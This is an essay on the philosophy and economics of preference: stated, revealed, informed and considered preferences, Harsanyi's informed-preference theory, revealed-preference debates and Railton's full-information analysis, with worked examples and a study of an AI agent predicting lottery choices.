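# Models of individual preference: values, beliefs, and the gap between stated and true preference

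## What preferences, values and beliefs are, and how they fit together

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, all things considered. Economists use preferences to explain and predict choices, and welfare economists and many moral philosophers also use them to judge how well someone's life is going. Both uses are complicated by the fact that people often say they want one thing, choose another, and would want a third if they knew more or thought longer. Models of individual preference are meant to explain these gaps by separating what a person values from what they believe. Fuller models also include what the person thinks each action will cause and how reflection might change their mind.

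"Preference" has a broader meaning in its technical sense than in everyday use. In ordinary talk, Bonnie may prefer an evening out with friends but stay at home because she promised to babysit. An economist would say that she preferred to stay at home, since her ranking of the options includes the promise. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives this example in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (2023), where he defines preferences as "total subjective comparative evaluations". "Total" means that they take into account everything the person thinks relevant, including duties. Preferences in this sense need not be selfish. For example, parents who choose shoes for a seven-year-old are usually thinking about the child.

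### Rankings, and the numbers that stand for them

Decision theorists study how a person's choices should fit with what that person wants and believes. They usually require the person's ranking of options to be complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any options X and Y, the person ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X, or both, in which case the person is indifferent. It is transitive if anyone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z.

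Completeness is easy to doubt. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. The question may have an answer that she would find if she thought about it, several possible answers with nothing to decide between them, or no answer at all. Reflection can discover an answer only if one already exists.

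The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving her with the original stamp and 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of earlier swaps, but she might stop if she remembers them. Indifference may also fail to be transitive. If 1,000 cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so a drinker may be indifferent between every adjacent pair and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

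A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options and equal numbers for ties. Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options can be represented this way. In Hausman's example, Jill lists her options on lined paper, best at the top, and then numbers the lines in any way that respects the order. Early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham thought of utility as a sensation like pleasure. In the modern sense, utility only indicates an option's place in the ranking, so it would be a mistake to say that Jill picks a banana because it has more utility.

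Numbers like Jill's represent only the order of the outcomes, so it makes no sense to average them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why with two 50-50 gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But relabeling the 5 as a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

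Weighing risks therefore requires numbers that also express how far apart the options are, and we can get them by asking about lotteries. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok gets 3/4. The end points are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

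John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a scale exists for anyone whose ranking of lotteries meets two further conditions. Continuity requires that some lottery between the best and the worst of three options be exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that the ranking of two lotteries stay the same when the same chance of the same prize is mixed into both. People violate independence fairly readily, as an example from the French economist Maurice Allais shows. Many people take a certain $2,400 over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people then take a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 replaced by a 66% chance of nothing in both options, so independence requires people who chose the certain $2,400 to choose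 the 34% chance of $2,400 as well. Some philosophers conclude that people who switch are irrational, and others conclude that the condition is wrong. Either way, the theory is easier to defend as a standard of consistency than as a description of how people choose.

### Desires, ends and beliefs

A person's preference can differ from their strongest desire. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist John Harsanyi gave the example of Jack, a heavy smoker who concludes after much soul-searching that the pleasure isn't worth the risk to his health. Jack decides to quit and seeks medical help, but he nearly always smokes when the urge comes. His desire to smoke may well be the more intense one. But if he could choose which of the two desires to have satisfied, he would choose the desire to quit, and Harsanyi defines Jack's preference by that choice. An economist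 who infers preferences from behaviour would have to conclude that Jack prefers to smoke.

A person's core values are the things they want for their own sake. An instrumental preference is a preference for something they want only as a means to something else. Most real preferences mix the two. In another of Harsanyi's examples, a listener might prefer one concert to another both for the music and for the chance of meeting friends there, but go to the other because the tickets cost less. Whether a person wants something as an end or a means can also change over time. An engineering student takes up mathematics because he needs it for calculations and ends up loving it, a process Harsanyi calls "transmutation".

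Beliefs differ from desires in that they can be true or false. If it isn't raining, the belief that it is raining is false, whereas the wish for rain is only unsatisfied. But beliefs often shape preferences. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a choice between two lottery tickets. Anyone would be indifferent until they learned which ticket was the winner. They would then prefer that ticket, but their preference for winning over losing would not have changed. Strohmaier and Messerli call the preference between tickets derived and the preference for winning fundamental.

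### One preference, two inputs

Expected-utility theory puts values and beliefs into a single formula. For each outcome that an option might have, multiply the probability that the person gives to the outcome by its value to that person, then add up the results:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome, given the option) × V(outcome)

A person who follows the formula prefers whichever option has the higher total. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. She puts the chance of acceptance at 0.4. Getting in is worth 20 to her, applying and being rejected is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. The total for applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she prefers to apply.

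A change in either her beliefs or her values could reverse that. If she lowered her estimate of the chance to below one third, the total would fall below zero. It would also fall below zero if her estimate stayed at 0.4 but she came to dread rejection more, so that a wasted effort counted for −14 instead of −10. In both cases she would stay at home and say that she would rather not apply. An onlooker who knows only this can't tell whether pessimism or dread stopped her, which is one reason it is hard to infer values from choices.

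In Harsanyi's best-known illustration, a man called Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Drug A is the best treatment, but Ron wrongly thinks drug B is, so he prefers B. Harsanyi gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose Ron values recovery at 1 and non-recovery at 0, and believes that B has a 0.8 chance of curing him and A has a 0.5 chance. The true chances are 0.2 for B and 0.9 for A.

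| | Drug A | Drug B | Ron prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Ron's beliefs | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | B |
| With the true chances | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 | A |

Ron's values are the same in both rows. He is sincere when he asks for B, and his choice is rational given his beliefs. But B is 70 percentage points less likely than A to do the one thing he wants from either drug. Learning the truth about either drug would be enough to change his mind. If he learned only that B works 20% of the time, he would switch to A, which he believes works 50% of the time. He would also switch if he learned only that A works 90% of the time, because he believes B works 80% of the time.

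### Causal understanding and reflection

Ron is wrong about what an action would cause, and beliefs of this sort make up a person's causal understanding. The expected-utility formula has no separate term for them because they are part of the probability of each outcome given the option. They are worth treating separately because someone can have the facts right and the causes wrong. Suppose Ron took his 0.8 from accurate hospital records, in which eight out of ten patients on B recovered, but doctors give B mainly for a milder pneumonia that usually clears up by itself. Ron then has a true belief about how often patients on B recover but a false one about what B would do for him. More records of the same kind would make him more confident without correcting the false belief.

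Everyday preferences depend just as much on causal beliefs. A shopper who thinks fluoride prevents cavities will prefer toothpaste with fluoride. If she stops believing this, she may well drop the preference, even though she wants healthy teeth as much as ever.

Reflection may change what a person values, or how much weight they give each value, without teaching them anything new about the world. Harsanyi describes a young man, Peter, who could become a mathematician or a historian. Mathematics would make better use of his talent for abstract reasoning, but history interests him more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mathematics scores 0.9 for use of talent and 0.4 for interest, and history scores 0.5 and 0.8. If Peter gives talent a weight of 0.6 and interest 0.4, mathematics wins by 0.70 to 0.62. If he thinks it over and swaps the weights but keeps the same scores, history wins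 by 0.68 to 0.60.

It is less clear what Peter did when he swapped them. Perhaps he discovered how much interest had mattered to him all along, in which case reflection gave him information about himself. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that reasons have no fixed weights until people assign them while deciding. On that view, Peter had no existing weight to discover. The split into values, beliefs, causal understanding and reflection is useful, but reflection is harder to separate from the other three than a drug's cure rate is from the wish to get well.

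### Four answers to what someone prefers

With these parts in hand, one can ask what Ron prefers and get more than one answer.

| Kind of preference | What it is | Ron's case |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | What the person says they prefer | B |
| Revealed | The ranking that an observer infers from what the person chooses | B, if he takes B with both drugs on offer |
| Informed | What the person would prefer if they had the relevant facts and used them | A |
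| Considered | What the person would prefer after both correcting factual errors and reflecting | A, unless reflection changes what he wants from treatment |

Harsanyi uses "actual preferences" for both statements and choices, but they need separate names because they can conflict. Jack says he prefers to quit, yet he chooses to smoke. He already knows the risks and has reflected on them, so more facts probably wouldn't change his preference. His statement therefore matches his considered preference, and his choice doesn't. Ron's statement and choice agree, but both rest on a mistake. Choices can be even more misleading. In Hausman's example, Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when she is only drugged. Anyone who inferred his preferences from that choice alone would conclude that he preferred death to eloping with her.

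Nobody can observe a person's informed or considered preferences. The philosopher Richard Arneson described "ideally considered preferences" as the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full relevant information, in a calm mood and with no errors of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, there seems to be no easy way to work these out from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. Ron's informed preference is easy to guess because almost everyone with pneumonia wants to recover. But Sigmund Freud, in his last and very painful illness, refused strong painkillers because he would rather suffer and think clearly. An observer who guessed his informed preference from what most patients want would have been wrong.

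Harsanyi once used the term "true preferences" for what he later called informed preferences, meaning what a person would prefer if better informed. He changed the term because the newer one describes this definition. The older term also implies an answer to the unresolved question of which preference is a person's own when what they say they want, what they choose, what they would want if they knew the facts, and what they would want on reflection all differ.

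## The view that preferences are what choices show

On one view, someone who takes tea when they could have had coffee prefers tea, and there is no further fact about what they really wanted. The American economist Paul Samuelson began this approach, now called revealed preference theory, in 1938. At the time, economists explained what people bought by the utility they got from it, but nobody could measure utility. Samuelson proposed to "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He would define preferences in terms of choices and leave mental states out of economics.

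### The weak axiom

Choices can show a ranking only if they are consistent. Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a person who chooses X when Y is available never chooses Y when X is available. Suppose a café offers Ana and Ben four different menus, and they each pick one drink from every menu.

| Drinks on offer | Ana picks | Ben picks |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, juice | Coffee | Coffee |
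| Coffee, tea | Coffee | Tea |
| Coffee, juice | Coffee | Coffee |
| Tea, juice | Tea | Tea |

Ana's choices satisfy the axiom, but Ben's violate it because he picks coffee over tea when juice is on the menu and tea over coffee when it isn't. There are 24 ways to pick one drink from each of these menus, and only six satisfy the axiom, one for each possible ranking of the three drinks.

The axiom compares choices two at a time, so it can miss a cycle. Suppose Cora picks coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee. If those are her only observed choices, they satisfy the axiom. But they would violate it if she also chose from all three drinks. If she picked coffee, for example, she would be rejecting juice, which she picks over coffee when those are the only two options. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out cycles of any length.

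Samuelson's own theory was about shoppers, who choose among the baskets of goods they can afford. Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2 one week, and a shopper spends £9 on one apple and four loaves. The next week the prices are reversed, and she spends £9 on four apples and one loaf. In each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £6. She violates the weak axiom because she chose each basket when she could have afforded the other.

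### From consistent choices to a utility function

We can recover Ana's utility function from her choices by giving each drink the number of other drinks she picks it over. Coffee gets two, tea gets one and juice gets zero. She always picks the available drink with the highest number.

Shopping records are harder to work with because they cover only a few of the budgets a shopper might have. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite record. Give the basket from each trip a utility, u, and give each trip a positive number, λ, for the value of an extra pound on that trip. For every pair of trips i and j, the numbers must satisfy:

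uᵢ ≤ uⱼ + λⱼ × (cost of basket i at trip j's prices − cost of basket j at those prices)

If basket i would have been cheaper on trip j than the basket the shopper bought, the bracket is negative, so basket i must have the lower utility. For the shopper with the apples and loaves, the bracket is −3 whichever basket is i, so each basket would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible. Afriat proved that suitable numbers exist exactly when the record contains no cycle of this kind. These numbers also give a utility for any basket the shopper has never bought, which is the smallest value of the right-hand side across all trips when the new basket takes the place of i.

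Utility came back into the theory as a summary of consistent choices. According to *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011), Samuelson meant his 1938 paper to do without unobservable quantities, but by 1950 he wanted to find everything that the theory of ordinal utility implies about behaviour. Economists still use the methods that grew out of his work, but most haven't followed him in defining preferences as choices.

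### The case for relying on choices

Some still defend the definition. The best-known modern defense is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005). Gul and Pesendorfer were responding to colleagues who wanted to use psychology and brain research to test economic models and measure welfare.

Part of the argument in "The Case for Mindless Economics" is about evidence. Suppose someone proposes a new theory of saving based on brain scans. If it predicts choices that the old theory doesn't, economists can test it by looking at choices. If it predicts the same choices, it adds nothing to economics. The paper says that "the testable implications of a theory are its content", a passage the economist Noah Smith quotes in his Noahpinion blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015). Another advantage of choices is that anyone can observe them. They are also costly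 to fake, because buying an opera ticket takes money that you could have spent on something else, while telling a survey that you love opera is free.

The other part is about who gets to judge people's preferences. In standard welfare economics, economists take those preferences as given and assess how well institutions serve them. An economist who uses another measure of welfare, such as happiness, is in effect recommending that people change their preferences or that someone in authority intervene on their behalf. Gul and Pesendorfer call this "social activism". If choices are the only standard, an expert has no basis for telling a person that they don't really want what they chose.

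This view can make sense of Jack, the smoker who wants to quit, because he also chose to seek medical help. Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation includes choices about which options to have. Someone may choose to keep cigarettes out of the house and still smoke whenever there are some around. An economist can describe the conflict using both choices, without deciding which one expresses what the person really wants.

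On Noahpinion, Smith objects to both parts of the case. Share prices depend on how much investors dislike risk and what they expect to happen, and price data alone can't show which of the two has changed. Surveys of investors' expectations might help to separate them. If the answers also helped to predict prices, they would be useful even to an economist who cared only about predicting behaviour. On welfare, Smith argues that judging it by choices is as much a moral decision as judging it by happiness. He seems to be right, because no record of choices can show that choices are the proper standard. He concedes that neuroscience had contributed little to economics in the decade after the essay.

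### Choices that rest on false beliefs

Daniel Hausman's main objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In *Revealed-Preference Theory* (Hausman 2011), he argues that Gul and Pesendorfer misdescribe what economists do. In practice, he says, economists treat preferences as subjective states that lead to choices only in combination with beliefs.

The philosopher Francesco Guala gives an example in which two people with opposite preferences make the same choice. Vincent and Tony both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but wrongly believes that it is closed.

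Watching Tony for longer wouldn't necessarily help. As long as he thinks Vesuvio is closed, he will keep going to Bella Napoli and satisfy the weak axiom every time. If he then learns that Vesuvio is open, he will go there instead, and an observer will record a violation even though his ranking of the two restaurants hasn't changed. Ron, who takes the wrong drug for his pneumonia, could be just as consistent. The axiom tests whether choices are consistent with each other, and choices based on a lasting mistake can be. A later section covers formal results showing that the problem is general.

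People also have preferences about things they can't choose. A voter may want one candidate to win, but she chooses only her own vote. To predict her vote in the next election, an economist needs to know which policies she wants and what she thinks each candidate would do.

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons. Physicists can't see electrons, but they don't conclude that electrons are just instrument readings. Likewise, economists can rely heavily on choices as evidence of preferences without treating them as the same thing.

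### Choices made from commitment

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a different objection in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you miserable, you are acting from sympathy, and your own welfare is part of the reason. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off but you try to stop it because it is wrong, you are acting from commitment. Someone acting from commitment may choose an option they expect to be worse for them than another available option.

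Sen described such people as acting against their own preferences. Whether they do depends on what "preference" means. If a person's preferences can reflect their duties, then Bonnie, who stays in to babysit because she promised to, does prefer to stay in. But Sen's objection still applies to using choices to measure welfare. Bonnie's choice would look the same if she were staying in out of love for looking after children, so an economist who counted it as a gain in her welfare might be wrong.

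Commitment can also lead people to violate the weak axiom. In a later example of Sen's, a polite dinner guest won't take the last apple from a fruit basket, so she takes nothing, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, which is the same pattern as Ben's, but there is nothing wrong with her reasoning.

The game theorist Ken Binmore replies that the numbers representing a person's preferences should already reflect motives such as commitment. He applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which Adam and Eve each play "Dove" or "Hawk". They get 3 each if both play Dove and 2 each if both play Hawk. If only one plays Hawk, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better with Hawk whatever the other does. On Binmore's view, if Eve plays Dove out of loyalty, she was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma,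 because the numbers misrepresented her preferences.

Lehtinen agrees that the numbers should include every motive, but argues that they can't come from the players' choices in the game, so someone has to know the players' preferences before the analysis begins. Eve chooses only between Dove and Hawk. She never chooses between an outcome in which both play Dove and one in which both play Hawk, so her play can't reveal which she prefers.

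### Describing options as the chooser sees them

Defenders of revealed preference theory can answer many of these examples by redescribing the options. They can say that Tony thought only one pizzeria was open, so he wasn't choosing between two. Taking the last apple is also different from taking one of two, so they can say the guest was never offered the same option twice.

Thoma (2020) develops this reply in *In defence of revealed preference theory*. She accepts what she calls a limited mentalism, in which economists take account of mental states when they describe a person's options but still treat preferences as patterns of choice. The description of each option should fit what the person believes about it and include any feature that would change their choice if they believed it was present or absent. Someone might drink coffee most mornings but tea before an important meeting, because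 she thinks tea will keep her calmer. Her preferences are consistent if "tea before a meeting" and "tea on an ordinary morning" are separate options. Economists don't need to know what went through her mind when she chose, and they can apply the same theory to people who make decisions in very different ways.

Another objection is that if preferences are only patterns of choice, saying that someone drank tea because she preferred it explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation doesn't have to identify a cause. On the account she favours, an explanation can bring many separate facts under one pattern, as a single ranking does for many choices.

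But redescribing options makes choices harder to observe, and being easy to observe was part of their appeal as evidence. Anyone can see that Tony and Vincent are in the same restaurant, but to know that they chose from different options, an economist has to find out what each of them believed, perhaps by asking. It is also hard to decide which features to include in a description without already knowing what the person cares about. The meeting belongs in the description because she wants to stay calm, and the colour of the cup can be left out because it doesn't matter to her.

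The weak axiom may also no longer rule out any choices. Ben's choice between coffee and tea depends on whether juice is available. If the availability of juice counts as a feature of the options, then "coffee when there is juice" and "coffee when there isn't" are different options, and Ben no longer violates the axiom. An economist who allowed every such distinction could make any set of choices consistent.

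Redescribing a choice also makes it easier for an expert to overrule the person who made it. Suppose Ron picks drug B, and an economist describes his choice as "the drug most likely to cure me". A doctor who knows that drug A is more likely to cure him can then say that Ron's own choice shows he prefers A. The economist could block that argument by describing the choice as "drug B", but would then have to say that Ron prefers the drug that is less likely to cure him.

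### An experiment with instructions and past choices

Despite these objections, choices may still be a better guide to people's preferences than what they say. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this by having people convey their preferences to an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. The sample, after exclusions, was 267 adults in the United States. Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for the agent with those choices still in view, and finally chose from 13 new pairs.

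Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 each subject's first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions. Each copy then predicted the subject's 13 new choices. The subjects had reason to take every stage seriously, because their bonus could depend on either copy's choices or on their own. They didn't know their later choices would be used to score the predictions.

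| What the model received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| The subject's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

The three-point advantage for choices is small but statistically significant. Past choices improved the predictions by nine points over knowing nothing about the subject, and written instructions improved them by six. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal inconsistencies like the one in Allais's example. The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with another model, GPT-5.4.

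Claude's instructions did about as well as the choices, so the preferences could be put into words, but most subjects weren't very good at doing so. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for Claude's. For subjects whose choices showed no Allais-type inconsistencies, instructions and choices worked about equally well. Each additional inconsistency went with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects with more inconsistencies may have had more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe than to act on.

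Individual results varied widely around the averages. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two worked equally well for 27%.

The experiment was well suited to revealed preference theory. The subjects could see the prizes and the probabilities, so they had little room for the kind of mistake Tony made, and they had no promises to keep. Ellis and Huang scored both methods by how well they predicted further choices. The results therefore show which method better predicts what people will choose, but not whether they choose what they really want.

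False beliefs did affect the subjects' one other choice. Before seeing the new lotteries, they had to decide whether an agent acting for them should use their past choices or their instructions. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the method that worked better for them, which isn't significantly different from guessing. Yet 82% of all subjects picked a method they expected to do at least as well as the other, so most weren't careless. Those who picked instructions believed on average that instructions worked better for them, when in fact their past choices did. Those who picked past choices were right on average about which method was better but greatly overestimated the difference. An observer who went only by what the subjects picked would conclude that many preferred the less accurate agent.

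## The view that true preferences are informed preferences

Harsanyi argued that in ethics and welfare economics, a person's utility function should represent informed preferences. When a choice rests on a mistake, the informed preference is what the person would have preferred without the mistake. Harsanyi measured a person's welfare by these preferences, but he accepted the use of actual preferences, whether stated or revealed, in other branches of economics.

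An actual preference also counts as informed if the person would keep it given better information. If they wouldn't, it is "mistaken", like Ron's preference for the wrong pneumonia drug. Either way, the standard comes from the person's own outlook. Harsanyi thought it morally unacceptable to ask a competent adult to live by someone else's values. He also thought nobody could rationally define another person's interests by outside values without an argument that those values were superior, and he found it hard to imagine such an argument.

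### Preferences that are not genuine

Harsanyi requires a true preference to be genuine as well as based on correct information. He describes two kinds of "spurious" preference. One comes from compulsion, as when someone with a neurosis washes his hands dozens of times a day. The other comes from self-deception. People pretend to like what is fashionable or sophisticated, and some eventually convince themselves and no longer know what they really prefer.

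This requirement fits awkwardly with the rest of the theory. The man at the sink may know that his hands are clean, so there is no false belief to correct. Harsanyi says that the washing is contrary to the man's true preferences "at a deeper level", but medical facts alone can't establish that. For hard cases, he offers the rule of thumb that the more pointless and incomprehensible the behaviour, the more likely it is that a psychological disturbance explains it. He applies this rule to a man imagined by the philosopher John Rawls, who spends all his time counting blades of grass. But whether behaviour looks pointless depends partly on the observer's values, which the theory was supposed to exclude.

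### How facts enter into a preference

Most everyday preferences involve little thought. Harsanyi calls them unreasoned and explains them by drives, which grow stronger when acting on them brings satisfaction and weaker when it brings frustration. This learning usually serves people well, but it can mislead them. Someone may dislike a man he has just met because his accent resembles a bad former teacher's, and never realise why. It also favours whatever a person happens to have tried. A man who has enjoyed coffee every morning for years has good reason to keep drinking it, but if he has hardly tried anything else, he can't conclude that it is the best morning drink for him. Harsanyi doesn't think this matters much, since a settled habit saves time and a slightly better drink would add little to the man's life.

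A reasoned preference comes from deliberation, which Harsanyi describes with his factual-assumptions model. Each option has attributes that the person cares about, some for their own sake and others only as means. How much an attribute matters depends on the person's attitudes, but whether an option has it is a question of fact. A reasoned preference is informed only if the person's factual assumptions are correct and cover everything important.

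His choice between two concerts shows how this works, again with invented figures. Suppose a listener called Nadia gives the attributes weights that add up to 1, and scores each concert from 0 to 1 based on her beliefs about it.

| Attribute | Weight | Concert A, as Nadia first believes | Concert A, after she hears about her friends | Concert B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the music | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
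| Musical education | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Meeting friends | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Nadia first prefers A, by 0.70 to 0.56, because she thinks her friends will be there. In fact they have changed their plans and aren't going to either concert. When she finds out, A's total falls to 0.40 and she prefers B, although her weights haven't changed.

A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine reasons, but Harsanyi doesn't commit himself to it. He says that a person who has settled what matters and what is true still has to decide which set of reasons is more important, and that this is usually a real decision.

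### What facts can settle

On this model, the facts determine which beliefs are correct, and a person's own drives and attitudes determine her ends. Harsanyi describes it as a modified version of David Hume's view that reason discovers facts but can't by itself move anyone to act. In the modified version, reason can suggest new ends, by finding out what something is like, as well as find the means to ends people already have. But even when a person knows all the facts, her drives still determine what she wants. So if two people have different informed preferences, the difference must come entirely from their attitudes, because correct information is the same for everyone.

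Peter is a young man choosing between mathematics and history. If he picks history, a friend could object that he has misjudged his abilities, that his interest won't last, or that he has little chance of a good job. These are factual claims, and if they are true, Peter may have chosen against his own informed preferences. But the friend has no basis for saying that he chose wrongly because mathematics is the more valuable subject, unless Peter wants to choose by that standard.

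An observer has to judge the facts using only the best information she has, so two doctors who disagree about pneumonia will disagree about which drug Ron would prefer if informed. Ron himself will always think that his informed preference matches his actual one, because he uses the same beliefs to work out both.

The theory therefore gives experts a lot of influence, and Harsanyi limits what they may do with it. He would allow force to stop people from harming themselves only if the damage would be "utterly intolerable" or if innocent bystanders would suffer serious harm. He does allow people to refuse their help. For example, you needn't buy an alcoholic another drink, but you have no right to use force to stop him from drinking.

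Harsanyi suggests two ways to work out what a person would prefer with better information. If an option has important advantages by the person's own standards and no significant drawbacks, it is fairly safe to assume that they would choose it if they knew this. If most people who know a benefit well value it highly, it is reasonable to assume that this person would too, unless something prevents them from enjoying it. Generalising from other people is riskier, as Freud's refusal of painkillers shows.

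### Means that become ends, and desires that won't go away

Ends can change without any correction of a false belief. The engineering student came to love mathematics without intending to, but Harsanyi thinks people can also bring about such a "transmutation" deliberately. A lonely man may set out to make friends purely because his life would be better with them. He then realises that he will benefit most if he comes to care about them for their own sake, so he tries to.

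Transmutation can also go wrong when people who first wanted money, status or fitness as a means build their lives around it, at the expense of things with much greater intrinsic value. Harsanyi says that these people act contrary to their own informed preferences. He may be right about someone who overestimates how much satisfaction another million will bring, or who has lost sight of friendships he still wants. But a man who knows all this and still wants the money has no false assumption to correct, and calling his end unworthy would mean judging him by someone else's values.

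Harsanyi considers drug addiction a good test of his theory because an addict has strong reasons both to quit and to continue. The drug reduces his control over his life, and he may lose his health, job and family because of it, but he enjoys the euphoria and dreads withdrawal. On this view, only his own well-considered judgment can show where his interests lie. If he concludes that he would be better off without the drug and seeks help, as Jack the smoker did, his informed preference is to quit. If he weighs the facts just as carefully and decides to continue, that is his informed preference. A dying patient who depends on painkillers has a much stronger case for continuing.

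The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a different test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly pictures, as vividly as possible, the likely consequences of satisfying a desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. If the desire survives, it is rational. One attraction is that nobody has to decide which of the person's judgments to trust. But an addict's craving might survive any amount of picturing, and it would then count as rational even if he were convinced he should quit. Harsanyi asks why the addict should let a psychological procedure outside his control overrule his own judgment. If picturing the consequences doesn't cure him, he could try medication or hypnosis.

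That seems a good answer to Brandt, but it also takes Harsanyi beyond correcting factual errors. The addict who wants to quit and the one who decides to continue may know exactly the same things about the drug, but they differ in which of their own desires they side with.

### Railton's adviser

Learning can also change people so much that their new preferences would not have suited them before. The philosopher James Griffin gives the example of someone who dislikes caviar now but would love it if he trained his palate. If his informed preference is for caviar, eating it today would seem to benefit him, even though he wouldn't enjoy it. Harsanyi replies that the example describes the preference too loosely. If the man knew the facts, he would prefer to eat caviar with a trained palate, but he still wouldn't want to eat it with an untrained one.

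Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a harder case. An uneducated labourer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and knows the joy of proving a difficult theorem. That self may want to spend the day proving another, but that preference has little bearing on what would be a good day for the labourer.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, deals with such cases by imagining a counterpart of an actual person, A. This counterpart, A-plus, has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and makes no errors in reasoning from ends to means. Railton asks what A-plus would want A to want if A-plus were about to find himself in A's position, rather than what A-plus wants for himself. A person's good, roughly, is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

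Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids, but he would still want Lonnie to want them. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear liquids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Railton thinks the difference between what people want and what is good for them can help explain outcomes like these.

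According to Railton, the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie and his surroundings, including his dehydration, his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, not because of the adviser's wishes. Railton compares the adviser to someone with ideal knowledge of physics who gives a certain rate of radioactive decay a one-in-five chance. The expert chooses that figure because of physical facts that don't depend on the choice. With a good enough theory of how desires change with beliefs, one could leave the adviser out.

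Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that this works for things people want for their own sake. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang argues that if no observer can tell whether David's adviser would want him to go, David's good seems to rest on whatever he himself thinks is good. If observers can tell from his present love of music, his good isn't independent of his state of mind. If they can tell only from a love of music that his adviser would acquire, David may have no reason to go, because he might not enjoy it.

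The first two parts of this argument look weak. There may be a fact about whether David would want to go even if nobody else can discover it. And when Railton calls a person's good independent, he means that it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about it. It can still depend on the person's psychology, since Lonnie's tastes help determine what is good for Lonnie. The remaining part is a serious problem, much the same as the labourer's.

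### Actual, informed and ideal theories

How serious these problems are depends on how much the person is assumed to know. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of theory, all of which hold that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer.

| Theory | Preferences that count | What the person must know |
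|---|---|---|
| Actual | The ones people happen to have | Nothing in particular |
| Informed | The ones people are able to form from accurate information and considerate judgment | Enough for the choice at hand |
| Ideal | The ones people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities | Everything |

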